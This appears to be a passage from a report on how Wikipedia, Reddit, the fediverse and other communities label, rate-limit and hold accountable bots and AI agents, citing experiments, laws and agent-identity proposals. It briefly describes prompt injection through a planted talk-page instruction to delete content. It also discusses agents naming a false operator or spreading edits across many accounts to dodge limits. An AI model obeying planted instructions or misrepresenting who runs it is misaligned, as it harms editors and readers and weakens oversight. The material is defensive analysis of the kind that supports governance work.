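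The company's own Answer Bot is different because it uses AI to write answers, which people then review. Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [policy]* lists a complaint that the company had not disclosed which model the bot used, and that the bot broke the main points of the company's own policy on generative AI. Knowing that a machine wrote an answer gives readers reason to be careful, but knowing which model wrote it would also help them spot its usual mistakes and notice when a new version behaves differently.

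| Device | Who sets it | Who checks it | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia name and user-page notice | Operator | Bot Approvals Group and other editors | Displays them |
| Wikipedia bot flag | Bureaucrat, at the group's request | Bot Approvals Group, before the bot gets it | Hides edits from the default recent-changes list and loosens limits |
| Reddit [App] label | Reddit, after registration or detection | Reddit | Displays it |
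| Mastodon automated setting | Account owner | Nobody by default; administrators on some instances | Displays it and sends the account type to other servers |
| Stack Exchange text credit | Person posting | Readers and moderators | Displays it as part of the post |

None of these labels distinguishes an AI agent from a bot that follows fixed rules. On Reddit, a reminder bot and an agent that chooses its own arguments could both be labelled "App". Wikipedia's user-page notice comes closest to what readers need, because it describes the task and how much a person is involved. A useful notice for an agent would also give its model, its instructions and the actions its software allows.

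### How people treat declared bots

Researchers have compared declared and undeclared bots on two of these sites. The earlier experiment predates chatbots such as ChatGPT by several years. In *Among the Machines*, Murgia and colleagues (2016) built a program that answered Stack Overflow questions about error messages from git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. The program posed as an ordinary user in the first run and revealed that it was a bot in the second. It worked identically both times but drew quite different reactions.

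That fits the idea that people respond to the label as well as the answer. But the runs came one after the other, so the questions and the readers could also have differed. The task was also narrow, and programmers with a broken command may judge a bot differently from people discussing a novel or asking for career advice.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger and better controlled test on Reddit. The researchers gave awards to fairly inexperienced users who had recently posted or commented in one of 12 subreddits about general advice or knowledge, such as r/lifehacks and r/books. They screened out sensitive topics. Each award cost a dollar, appeared as a badge on the post, and came with a private message of up to 100 characters.

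Some messages came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's and began "Hi, Reddit stranger". Others came from an obvious bot and began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear logic, empathy or moral integrity, or that the post had won a lottery. The two kinds of account and four reasons made eight conditions, and a ninth group received nothing. The 2,442 cases were randomly assigned to the nine groups, with between 263 and 275 in each.

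Software gave all the awards, including those from the "human" accounts. It controlled a web browser because Reddit's API no longer let outside programs give awards. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting the same automated process, which suits a test of labels. It ran from April 2025 to January 2026, before Reddit announced the [App] label. At the time, Reddit users still relied largely on an informal code called Bottiquette, which encourages developers to put "bot" in the account's name.

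Recipients were significantly more likely to reply to an apparent human than to a bot. So few answered the bot that the researchers could not compare its four messages. When the sender seemed human, the message that gave a lottery as the reason drew fewer replies than those that praised logic (p = 0.003) or moral integrity (p = 0.038).

Oda and colleagues then compared what each recipient wrote in the 12 hours after the award with what the same person had written in the week before. No kind of award significantly increased how much people wrote. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer posts and comments than the group that got nothing (p = 0.027), and fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Their tone was also less positive (p = 0.037), although only 545 people across all the groups had written enough for the researchers to measure tone.

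The lottery result may be due to chance. Nine groups make 36 possible pairs, so on any single measure one or two pairs should cross the usual 5% threshold even if the groups don't differ. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected values. With their planned correction for all 36 pairs, the smallest p-value would need to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant, and none of the lottery results comes close.

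The lottery results also do not isolate the effect of the label, since a pointless message may annoy people whoever sends it. Praise from the bot did not significantly reduce how much people wrote, and the researchers report no significant difference between the bot's lottery and the apparent human's.

The difference in replies is the stronger finding, but it doesn't necessarily mean people are hostile to bots. People may skip thanking a bot because they assume nobody will read the message. Other experiments that Oda and colleagues review suggest that people react less emotionally to machines, with less gratitude and less anger. In some games, however, players were more likely to pay to punish a freeloader they believed to be a bot.

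These results apply only loosely to AI agents, because nobody had to decide whether to trust a bot's argument in a public thread. Each recipient got one short private message, and other users could see the badge but not who had given it. The researchers considered adding public comments written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, but found it extremely hard to make them varied and believable. Newer models would probably do better. The researchers also acknowledge that they used mild deception and did not get the recipients' consent. This report later discusses a more serious dispute over undeclared AI accounts in the subreddit r/changemyview, along with methods for finding such accounts.

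### Why an operator might keep quiet

Operators can avoid any disadvantages of labelling a bot by keeping quiet, unless somebody finds out. If communities respond to labelled bots with hostility or bans, they penalize careful operators while the least scrupulous escape.

The Reddit experiment suggests that much of what a bot loses by being labelled is conversation. A weather bot can be useful even if nobody replies to it, but an agent built to sell a product, win an argument or make friends needs people to answer, so its operator has the most to gain from not disclosing that it is automated. Members would also most want to know that these agents are automated. Oda and colleagues expect manipulators to respond by imitating deeper human conversation, and conclude that labels for artificial agents are essential.

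A ban on all AI agents does more harm than the loss of a few replies, because it gives operators a reason not to declare their agents. Declaring one amounts to reporting it for removal. Gizmodo reported that after Wikipedia banned an AI agent in 2026, the agent blogged that it had been treated unfairly. Whether or not the ban was justified, another operator could easily conclude that the next agent should disclose less about itself.

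Leaving an automated account unlabelled also carries risks. Six months after the Reddit experiment began, Reddit shadow-banned two of its "human" accounts, hiding their activity without notice, although the others continued undisturbed. In the fediverse, an honest label can lower the risk of a ban. Rundle (2023), in *So you want to make a fediverse bot?*, first advises developers to identify a bot as a bot. He offers this and his other tips as ways to make an administrator less likely to ban the bot and shout at its owner.

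Labels can reduce hostility partly because they let people filter posts. Suppose a bot answers every mention of its name with a haiku, and half the members of an instance enjoy it. If its posts carry a hashtag, the other half can hide them instead of having to put up with the bot or ask for its removal. Filtering works less well for an agent that edits a shared article, because a reader who hides the edit from a list of changes still sees the altered article.

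Labels also help moderators judge whether an automated account is run in good faith. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked "Automated" on Mastodon?* tells newcomers that the "Automated" mark is a good sign, because the owner chose to add it and bad bots usually hide what they are. This is sound advice for now, but it would become less reliable if administrators became lenient towards marked accounts, because spammers could add the mark as easily as anyone else.

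A missing label is more useful to moderators than one that is present. On Hachyderm, an unlabelled bot breaks a rule whatever it posts, so an administrator can act without first deciding whether the posts are spam or the owner means well. A newcomer may have missed the box for labelling a bot, which is empty by default, and a message to the owner would usually fix that. An owner who leaves the box empty after a warning is much harder to excuse.

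Labelling depends on the community allowing declared agents. Wikipedia rewards declared bots with the bot flag and looser limits, and Reddit lets registered apps stay. A community that bans all agents can still write a labelling rule, but few operators are likely to follow it.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have disclosure laws, but they cover different bots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious, by building the disclosure into the design of any system meant to interact directly with them. Providers are, broadly, those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it or put it into use under their own name. An agent that replies in a Reddit thread fits the description of a system that interacts directly with people well, but one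 that silently edits a Wikipedia article fits it less clearly. However, another part of Article 50 requires those who use AI systems professionally to disclose some AI-generated text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act would not cover most of the older bots, because simple programs that only carry out rules written by people generally fall outside its definition of an AI system. A conventional link-repair bot therefore needs its name and notice because of Wikipedia's rules rather than the Act.

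California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019 and applies regardless of the technology behind an account. As passed in 2018, it covers accounts whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated. It forbids using such an account to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law therefore does not cover an undeclared agent used only to improve encyclopedia articles. It also places no duty on platforms, and it applies only on sites with at least 10 million American visitors a month, which includes Reddit and Wikipedia but not most fediverse instances.

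## Limits on speed, volume and tasks

A label tells people that an account is automated but doesn't slow it down, so communities also limit how fast a bot may work, how much it may post and which tasks it may do. Some of these limits protect servers from too many requests at once, and others protect the attention of people who check edits or read a feed. A limit that protects one may not protect the other. For example, a program that adds one plausible but false paragraph every ten minutes puts almost no load on a server but gives people 144 paragraphs to check each day.

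### Protecting the servers

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has a setting called maxlag that makes bots wait when the database is busy. Wikimedia keeps several copies of its databases, and when edits arrive quickly, some copies fall behind. MediaWiki's *Maxlag parameter*, a page of the software's manual, describes a loop:

1. The bot adds "maxlag=5" to its request, meaning that it will tolerate a delay of five seconds.
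2. The server looks up the delay of the slowest copy. If this is within five seconds, the server carries out the request.
3. If the delay is longer, the server refuses the request and returns an error with the current delay and a recommended waiting time.
4. The bot waits at least five seconds and sends the request again. It repeats this until the delay has fallen or it gives up.

The loop gives people priority, because rejecting a person's edit wastes their time, while a bot can wait for a quieter hour. Programs may omit the setting when a user is waiting for the result. An AI agent that edits while its operator waits in a chat window could arguably qualify for this exemption, even if the job takes hundreds of requests.

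Maxlag also works only for bots that use it. The 2026 Wikimedia Phabricator thread *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* describes a case in which some programs did and others didn't. From 25 March, Wikidata repeatedly reported long delays. Pywikibot, a toolkit for writing bots, tolerates a delay of five seconds by default and gives up after 15 attempts. In one log, it waited almost two and a half minutes in total, then stopped with an error. People could still edit through the website, and one editor was using QuickStatements, a batch-editing tool, to import library data at more than 200,000 edits a day. One operator wrote that bots obeying the limit kept crashing and that other editors complained the bots needed fixing.

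The developer of QuickStatements 3.0 explained that the tool used a different interface, where maxlag did not apply but each user could make at most 90 edits a minute. When the server rejected an edit there, it sent a recommended waiting time, sometimes as long as six hours. In January the developer had made the tool ignore these recommendations and use its own gradually lengthening waits, because users complained that their batches stalled. The Wikimedia Foundation's API guidelines require operators to follow such instructions to slow down.

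QuickStatements may not have caused the delays, which started growing again on a day when it made few edits. A member of the team handling the problem blamed several users for straining Wikidata's query service. If that is right, the bots that followed the limits had stopped editing because of a load that had little to do with them.

The Foundation has since added limits that do not depend on a bot's cooperation. Tweed (2026) announced them on 2 March in *New global API rate limits*, saying that automated requests had risen since 2024 and were putting an unsustainable load on the servers. Ten days later, Kinzler (2026) reported that the first limits were in force for bots and browsers that had not logged in. Developers can get higher limits by identifying their programs or logging in, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Bots that a community has approved on any wiki get a very high limit.

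This gives operators a practical reason to declare busy agents, such as those that sent Wikimedia millions of requests, but not slow ones.

Reddit counts API requests separately for each app. *Reddit API Pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from Xpoz, which sells access to Reddit data, gives the free limit as 100 requests a minute. *Rate Limits*, from the documentation of the RedditWarp programming library, gives it as 996 in ten minutes, which is nearly the same rate but lets an app use its allowance in a burst. Stack Exchange counts requests by the day.

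Reddit's limit will soon matter much less. In August 2026 the company told developers it would keep supporting limited public access to its API, but eight weeks later it announced the end of that access (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). It stopped accepting new requests for access on 31 October. Unregistered apps start to lose access on 12 January 2027, and the rest lose it in March unless they have a written agreement. Most bots will have to move to Reddit's Developer Platform, where the company can slow them down directly.

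Protecting servers this way also hurts people who weren't scraping. On 13 November Reddit ended its RSS feeds because scrapers used them heavily. The feeds let news-reading software follow a subreddit without logging in. Moderators can get alerts through an app instead, but Rijo notes that people who used feeds for communities they don't moderate got no replacement. The change doesn't affect AI agents that use an ordinary browser.

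### Protecting reviewers' attention

Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. This is a generally accepted norm that leaves room for judgement. Urgent work, such as removing vandalism, can go faster than work that can wait, such as renaming categories. Bots without the bot flag should edit more slowly than flagged ones because their edits appear in other people's watchlists. Even after its trial, a bot should run slowly enough for people to review its edits when necessary, except on the most urgent work.

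At 20 edits a minute, a bot makes 1,200 edits an hour. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each edit, checking an hour of the bot's work takes ten hours. Checking a full day of its work would take 240 hours, or 30 volunteers each working an eight-hour shift.

Nobody checks every edit a bot makes, and limits on speed and volume make sense only in combination with approval and spot checks. Suppose a link-repair bot gets 5% of its edits wrong. Someone who checks 60 edits at random, which takes half an hour, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Because the bot follows a fixed rule, the operator can often trace that mistake to a fault in the rule and list every page where it applied.

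A sample of an AI agent's edits reveals common errors just as well, but the reviewer learns much less from each error about where the others are. The sample is also likely to miss rare errors. If an agent invents a source once in every 1,000 edits, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including an invented source. Even if it did, the reviewer would have to search for the others one at a time.

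An agent's edits may also take longer to check. A reviewer can see in seconds whether a link works, but comparing a new paragraph with its sources might take 15 minutes. Checking ten such paragraphs would take two and a half hours, as long as checking 300 link repairs, which a bot can make in 15 minutes at the maximum normal speed. A limit on the number of edits doesn't account for this difference. A limit on the amount of new text, or on the number of an agent's unchecked edits, would more closely reflect the time reviewers need.

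In the fediverse, feed space is usually the scarce resource. Small instances may have only a dozen users, so one busy bot can dominate the list of recent posts. Rundle recommends that announcement bots post at most three times a day, unless they have a specific reason to post on another schedule, such as imitating Big Ben. He also recommends "unlisted" posts, which anyone can see but don't appear in public timelines.

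The small instance datasci.social has a stricter limit. *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) restricts each automated account there to one post a day unless the moderators permit more. The administrators introduced the rule after a few new accounts began posting frequently. They wanted to prevent disruption to the local feed and unnecessary use of resources.

On Reddit, repetition has been a more useful sign of trouble than speed. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an October changelog in which Reddit describes testing a 12-hour wait for people who post substantially similar content in too many communities. The restriction is suited to catching copied advertisements, but a language model can write a different version for each subreddit, and the software would then have to detect that 20 differently worded posts advertise the same product.

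### Many slow accounts

Who or what a limit counts matters as much as the number it allows.

| Limit | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia's norm for bots | 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | Each bot |
| Wikidata's limit, as QuickStatements' developer describes it | 90 edits a minute | Each user |
| Reddit's free API limit | About 100 requests a minute | Each app |
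| datasci.social's rule | One automated post a day | Each account |
| tucson.social's rule | At most five of a community's last 20 posts | All bots together |

Suppose an operator runs 120 accounts, each making ten edits an hour. Each account looks slow, because its rate is less than a hundredth of the normal maximum for a bot. Together they make 1,200 edits an hour, which take reviewers ten hours to check, the same as for one bot at full speed. The accounts could also take turns, so that none seems to work through the night.

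Even a slow agent can make many edits if it never stops. Adair quotes Ilyas Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor who proposed the site's 2026 guideline on AI-generated content, as warning that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". A person making one edit every five minutes, an ordinary pace, might stop after two hours and 24 edits, while an agent that kept the same pace all day would make 288. A daily or weekly limit would reveal this difference, but a per-minute limit would not.

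Wikimedia's written rules partly address operators who use many accounts. English Wikipedia treats bot accounts as alternative accounts of their operator, and the Foundation's API guidelines forbid operators to circumvent a limit placed on them. An operator who spread requests over 120 accounts to get around such a limit would break the guidelines, even if each account stayed within its own allowance. But the software counts requests by account and client, so someone has to discover that these share an operator before anyone can enforce the rule.

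tucson.social's *Automation Guidelines* limit the combined share of posts from all bots. At least 75% of the last 20 posts in a community should come from people, and no single bot should use up the remaining quarter. A community where people write 200 posts a day therefore has room for about 66 automated ones, while a community with three human posts has room for one. Because bots share the limit, an operator gains nothing by splitting a declared bot into ten. Administrators can make exceptions, such as for a community created to share automatic daily programming challenges.

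A shared limit depends on knowing which posts are automated. If undeclared agents write half of the posts counted as human, they make room for more declared bots. Whoever posts first could also use up the limit before well-behaved operators can post. For AI agents on Wikipedia, a shared limit might work best on something volunteers can count directly, such as the number of agent-written changes waiting for review on a topic.

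### Which tasks a bot may do

Wikipedia also restricts which tasks bots may do, because some are unsuitable at any speed. Its bot policy bars unsupervised bots from making "context-sensitive changes", which would normally need a person's attention. Its examples include correcting spelling or punctuation, converting British spellings to American ones, and adding a notice that an article uses vague, evasive wording. A bot that corrected "recieve" everywhere would also alter a quotation from a letter whose author misspelled the word.

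The stated reason for the rule is that a programmer generally cannot foresee every case in which such a change would be wrong. An operator may get an exception by showing that no changes will be wrong, for example by using a copy of the database to list every intended edit.

Language models weaken the original reason because they can often tell a quotation from an ordinary sentence. They don't remove the need for evidence, though, and the exception is still a sensible test. An operator could have the model propose 5,000 spelling corrections, check the list, and let a simple bot make only the approved changes. This would use the model's ability to interpret context without letting it edit directly.

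Bots should usually make cosmetic changes, such as tidying spaces in an article's code without affecting what readers see, only as part of a more substantial edit, because these changes clutter page histories and watchlists. Bots should also not assign people to categories, since a mistake could attach a false description to a living person. The policy requires a person to check the list of affected articles before a bot adds a sensitive category.

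The approval requirement for large-scale page creation originally covered articles but now covers most pages meant for readers, including portals and visible categories. After a community discussion in 2022, editors decided that most mass-created articles must cite at least one independent, reliable source with significant coverage of the subject. The policy suggests creating pages in small batches, or placing drafts on a volunteer project's pages and moving each one into the encyclopedia after a person reviews it.

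A bot that publishes articles in bulk can change the character of a whole encyclopedia. One bot has written most of the articles on the Cebuano and Waray editions of Wikipedia, by some estimates between 80% and 99% of them. It used no language model and wrote mostly about living things and places. An AI agent could cover a much wider range of subjects, so holding each of its drafts for review would suit it well and would limit publication to the pace of the reviewers.

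The rule on bot-like editing is the easiest of these to apply to an agent. If fast or large-scale edits go against consensus, or contain errors that an attentive person would not make, it does not matter under the policy who or what made them. The person responsible must stop or may lose the right to edit. An administrator therefore does not have to prove that an account is automated before acting, and an operator cannot avoid the rule by claiming to have clicked "save" each time.

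Editing fast briefly is not disruptive in itself under this rule, and the rule might not cover a slow agent that makes one bad edit a day. Editors could still object to that edit under the ordinary rules on sources and accuracy. The rule also takes effect only after some damage has occurred, so it is a poor substitute for deciding in advance what a bot may do.

### What counts as one task for an AI agent

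Wikipedia approves bots task by task and defines each task quite narrowly. If a bot archives discussions for one volunteer project, its operator doesn't need a new request to change the age at which it archives them, but would probably need one to archive another project's discussions. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need further approval to remove deleted files from them.

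By that standard, "improve articles about bridges" covers dozens of tasks. The agent could repair links, rewrite introductions, add measurements, rename pages or nominate an article for deletion, and each would raise different objections. According to Gizmodo, TomWikiAssist was instructed to edit Wikipedia. That is even broader, and approving it as one task would amount to approving the agent as an editor.

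Splitting the instruction into separate approvals would solve only part of the problem. An agent with permission to repair links and add measurements might decide that a bridge's article needs both, then write a new sentence to connect them. The operator and another editor could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence was part of the job. Even an approval restricted to certain pages and kinds of edit would therefore need a rule for when the agent must stop and ask.

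### Tasks that members write themselves

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for setting such boundaries on Discord, a platform of separate chat communities called servers. Members write the tasks of a shared bot in ordinary language. Each task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes what it should do. In one server's task, the trigger was angry or aggressive language, and the action was to answer like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. A language model checks each message on its own against the triggers, and if one fits, another instance of the model writes the reply. Each reply shows the name of the task that produced it, so members know which task to change if they dislike it.

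A member proposes a new task or a change to an existing one, and others can edit the proposal and discuss it. By default, three members must vote for a proposal before anyone can put it into effect. Before voting or saving an edit, members must judge at least one test case, which shows an imaginary message and the bot's actual reply to it.

The system designs these cases to expose weaknesses in the bot's instructions. It searches the instructions for ambiguous phrases, overly narrow wording, and possible harm to the community, such as discouraging newcomers. For each weakness, it writes a message that might trigger the problem and runs the bot on it. It keeps the case only if the reply shows the weakness, then selects five cases for members to see. When somebody edits the instructions, it also reruns the saved cases to check whether the change has spoiled a reply that was fine before.

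Kuo and colleagues first tested the awkward cases with 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine sets of bot instructions, with five awkward cases and five ordinary test cases in random order. Most said the awkward set revealed more problems, without knowing how either set was made. Individual awkward cases also got higher average ratings for revealing ways to improve the instructions (4.1 compared with 3.5) and for showing where people might disagree (3.9 compared with 3.2).

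The researchers then gave the system to 31 members of six Discord servers for five days. The servers had between five and 429 members and included a research lab, a band's fan community and a student organisation. Participants wrote 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. Specific cases prompted 59% of their edits, while 37% dealt with general issues. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.10 for how well the bot reflected their community and 6.31 for how far the cases helped them improve it. They gave a lower average, 5.45, for how far the cases brought out differences of opinion.

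Some of the decisions are more informative than the ratings. One group considered a bot that would jokingly "gaslight" people, and hesitated to approve it after test replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was divided over a task that mentioned religion but accepted it after seeing how the bot would respond. Both groups judged replies they could read instead of guessing what an instruction would lead to.

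The study shows that small groups can use the method, but not that it makes bots safer. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to put at least three tasks into operation, so the amount of activity is weak evidence of what communities would do unprompted. The ratings record what participants thought of their own bots. Other members of the servers took no part in the design, and in the largest server three votes represented less than 1% of members. The bot could only write single replies and could not ban people or edit pages.

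For Wikipedia, the test cases would be more useful than the voting. A reviewer could test how an agent responds to a bridge with two disputed construction dates, or to an editor who undoes its change, and rerun the same cases whenever the developer replaced the model. This requires an operator willing to submit the agent for testing, and a community can't shape the instructions of an agent whose operator never appears.

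### When bots undo one another's work

Botender's test cases checked each task separately, and one participant wanted warnings about conflicting triggers. Wikipedia's editors have faced the same problem with bots run by different operators. Two bots with sensible rules can undo each other's edits indefinitely if one replaces a link with a newer address and the other restores the old one.

Whether Wikipedia should restrict bots from reversing each other's edits depends on how often those reversals are conflicts. If they are a serious problem, as *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova and colleagues) argues, Wikipedia should restrict them. If most are routine maintenance, as Geiger and Halfaker found, a restriction would mostly obstruct useful work.

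Addbot's planned removal of redundant links averaged five edits a minute, only a quarter of the usual maximum, so a speed limit would not have distinguished Addbot from any other bot. A strict limit on undoing other bots' edits would have stopped it, though the communities concerned wanted the links gone. Public discussion of the task settled whether the reversals were legitimate, which their speed and number could not have shown.

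Tsvetkova and colleagues identified a real risk of conflict between bots, even if their count exaggerated it. Reviewers assess each bot mainly on its own before approving it, so a conflict may appear only when two bots edit the same page. Conflicts are easier to resolve when each bot has a written task, because editors can see which rule is out of date and ask one operator to change it.

AI agents would make such conflicts harder to sort out. Two agents asked to improve the same article might disagree about its opening sentence, and neither would be following a fixed rule that someone could correct. They could also reword the sentence each time, so software that looks for exact reversals would miss the conflict. A limit on how often an agent may change the same passage within a day would at least bring people in before the page history filled up. The limit should count all of an operator's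 agents together, or the operator could avoid it by using another account.

### Keeping bots away from pages and people

Editors can also settle a conflict by keeping a bot off a particular page. On Wikipedia, they can add a template, a reusable piece of page code, that marks the page as off limits to bots. The template works only on bots programmed to check for it before saving and to respect it, which the bot policy describes as a feature operators may wish to add.

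Editors use another template to show that they are in the middle of a major edit. A bot that tidies up after other editors can check for this notice and stay away to avoid conflicting changes. The template's instructions allow the bot to ignore the notice if nobody has edited the page for more than two hours. Otherwise, a forgotten notice could keep bots away permanently.

An AI agent might understand either notice without any special code, because it can read the page. But it might also treat the notice as irrelevant to its goal, or edit the page through the API without reading the notice. Operators would do better to put the check in the software that carries out the agent's edits, where the model cannot skip it.

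Messages to people raise a different issue, because the burden of an unwanted one falls on the recipient. Wikipedia encourages an opt-out for non-critical messages from bots that deliver newsletters and other notices. Opting out works tolerably when there are few bots and each sends something most recipients want. If 50 agents each sent one unsolicited message, a person would have to read the messages and opt out 50 times.

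Rundle describes a fediverse norm that a bot should not follow or mention anyone, or like or share their posts, unless that person has agreed. People can agree by following the bot, sending it a code word such as "START", or mentioning it with a specified phrase. An agent that searches for people discussing bicycles and offers them advice breaks this norm, however good the advice is. The Reddit experiment that sent people awards and private messages would have broken it too.

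tucson.social's opt-in rule adds consent from the moderators who run a community. An administrator may override it for a bot that benefits the whole instance, but moderators can still opt out. Commands must begin with a mention of the bot, so that someone asking for a reminder wakes only the bot they had in mind.

Requiring consent before contact is the limit that carries over most easily to AI agents. It applies however fast an agent is and however it works, it doesn't require predicting what the agent will write, and a person who receives an uninvited message can recognise the breach at once. It is less useful for Wikipedia articles, because nobody owns a page and so no single editor can consent to an agent's changes on behalf of all its readers.

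## Who answers for an automated account

On Wikipedia, a bot's operator must keep it within its limits and put things right when it exceeds them. The site's bot policy makes the operator responsible for the bot account's contributions and requires the bot's user page to prominently identify the operator's own account.

### What a Wikipedia operator owes

If a faulty link-repair bot breaks 400 citations, the policy requires its operator to repair them. Other editors may help but don't have to. Some operators let other people change a bot's settings or switch it off through a wiki page, but they remain fully responsible for what the bot does.

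To run any bot, operators must also answer questions and complaints promptly and civilly. People should normally be able to raise problems on English Wikipedia itself. A discussion page on another Wikimedia site is acceptable if the same login works there and the bot's pages point to it clearly. Operators may also take reports by email or on the coding site GitHub, but only in addition to a discussion page, because GitHub requires a separate account and an email can reveal the sender's identity. People who edit without an account must still be able to complain.

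The ban on answering through the bot's account matters more for AI agents than for older bots. A link-repair bot cannot discuss its mistakes, so a reply has to come from a person. An agent can answer every complaint with a polite apology even if its operator reads none of them, so the apology is poor evidence that anyone knows about the problem or will fix it.

### Bots that take instructions from other people

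Some bots act on request, such as when an editor asks one to fill in missing details in an article's citations. Wikipedia prefers such bots to use OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program to act through their accounts without giving it their passwords. The edit then appears under the name of the editor who requested it, and that editor is responsible for it as for any other edit they make.

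Sometimes the bot has to use its own account, for instance because the action needs special rights. The policy then sets three conditions:

- **Disclosure:** the bot publicly names the user who directed the edit, usually with a link in the edit summary.
- **Verification:** the bot confirms that user's identity by a method that is hard to fake, such as a wiki login. Sensitive actions may need stronger checks.
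- **Competence:** everyone who directs the bot has the skill and knowledge to stay within what the community has agreed.

An AI agent can easily break the verification rule without its operator noticing. Suppose an agent reads a comment on an article's discussion page asking it to delete the section on a bridge's collapse. If it complies, it has followed a stranger's instructions without any check of who they are. Attackers also plant such instructions, a technique called prompt injection. To follow the rule, an operator would have to make the agent treat everything it reads on the site as information and accept instructions only through a verified channel.

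A company may run one commercial agent service for millions of customers, each of whom can tell it to edit Wikipedia. The company could verify and disclose a customer's username, but it could hardly know whether each customer understands Wikipedia's rules. If the agent edited through the customer's own account, other editors would at least know whom to approach.

### What the other communities know

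Reddit the company knows more about operators than the site's moderators do, because operators apply to the company for access. Moderators see an account name and perhaps an [App] label. They can message the account, but they have no general power to find out who runs it.

When a program posts through a user's Stack Exchange account, that user loses reputation if others vote the posts down. The community can therefore hold someone accountable without knowing who wrote the program.

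In the fediverse, any administrator can require bot operators to answer complaints as a condition of staying on the instance. Administrators elsewhere can complain to the bot's home administrator before resorting to a block. But if the bot runs as its own server, that administrator is the operator they are complaining about.

Makhortykh and colleagues found in 2020 that Telegram, a messaging service, required a phone number from a bot's developer but not for the bot account itself. The company may therefore be able to trace the person behind a bot without showing the number to other users.

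### Why a pseudonym can be enough

Wikipedia demands more of bot operators than the other communities do, although it does not ask for their legal names. This works because established operators risk losing trust they spent years earning. If someone with 20,000 edits and three approved bots ignores complaints, they may lose their approvals, and other editors will be more suspicious of their future requests.

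The operator's own account is also at risk. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over operators' conduct, but editors can take a complaint about it through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process. If an administrator loses their administrator rights in a dispute, any bots they run with those rights immediately lose them too.

A newcomer has no standing to lose. Opening an account takes a few minutes, so an owner loses very little when a week-old account is banned. AI agents could also make standing easier to acquire. An agent could make small, harmless edits for six months and build a respectable history with almost no human effort. Editors would then have to ask how an account earned its record as well as how long the record is.

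An agent may also name the wrong person. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that TomWikiAssist answered editors' questions about its operator. Such an answer is weak evidence on its own, because a language model can invent a name and an operator can instruct it to give someone else's. If the agent names an established editor, others can ask that editor to confirm from their own account that they operate it.

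Checking who runs an agent is harder when the supposed operator has no account. Wikipedia's harassment policy forbids posting an editor's real name or employer unless that person has disclosed it on the site, and Reddit also prohibits sharing people's private information. These rules protect volunteers from harassment, and a mistaken accusation could harm someone who has never run an agent. A good system for AI agents would therefore let communities reach a responsible person without publishing that person's name.

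### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session or running agent, with a particular user and history. The model's name would not be enough to identify an instance. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release can share both a version label and a hash, a short code calculated from the model's contents.

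The company that runs the system for users would issue the ID and send it with the agent's requests. A basic ID would contain a unique string and links to the system's documentation, a record of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. A site receiving the ID would need to check that nobody had altered it on the way, that the named company had issued it, and that it belonged to this agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery. To stop one agent from copying another's ID, the company would also have to bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's output.

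In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum blocks the agent and reports its ID to the company running it. Because the reports share an ID, the company can see that the trouble has a single source, shut the agent down and notify its user. Moderators would see the ID and its attached information, but not necessarily the user's name. On Reddit, the ID could also show that one agent was behind accounts in several subreddits, which their usernames would not show.

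A dishonest operator could get around this by starting a new instance to get a clean ID, borrowing somebody else's, or running a model on their own computer with no ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites could restrict systems without IDs, for example by limiting their speed, but should not shut them out. They also warn that relying too heavily on IDs that are easy to fake could lead to false accusations against users.

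An instance ID does not by itself identify a responsible person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when needed, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

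This would fit Wikipedia's privacy rules well. Editors could see that an agent had a verified operator, and in a serious case the Wikimedia Foundation could ask the intermediary for the operator's name. The paper leaves open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds. For volunteers this is the most important detail, because an intermediary that responds only to courts would be little help when an agent makes a hundred bad edits.

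Badges of trust can also attract untrustworthy people. The paper's example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A badge for answerable agents could likewise attract untrustworthy operators if it were easy to get and nobody checked whether operators replied to complaints.

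### Proof that someone authorised the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a site to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data.

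| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User ID token | The login provider, such as Google | Information about the user |
| Agent-ID token | The login provider, after the user or the agent's vendor registers the agent | A unique identifier and, optionally, the agent's capabilities and limits |
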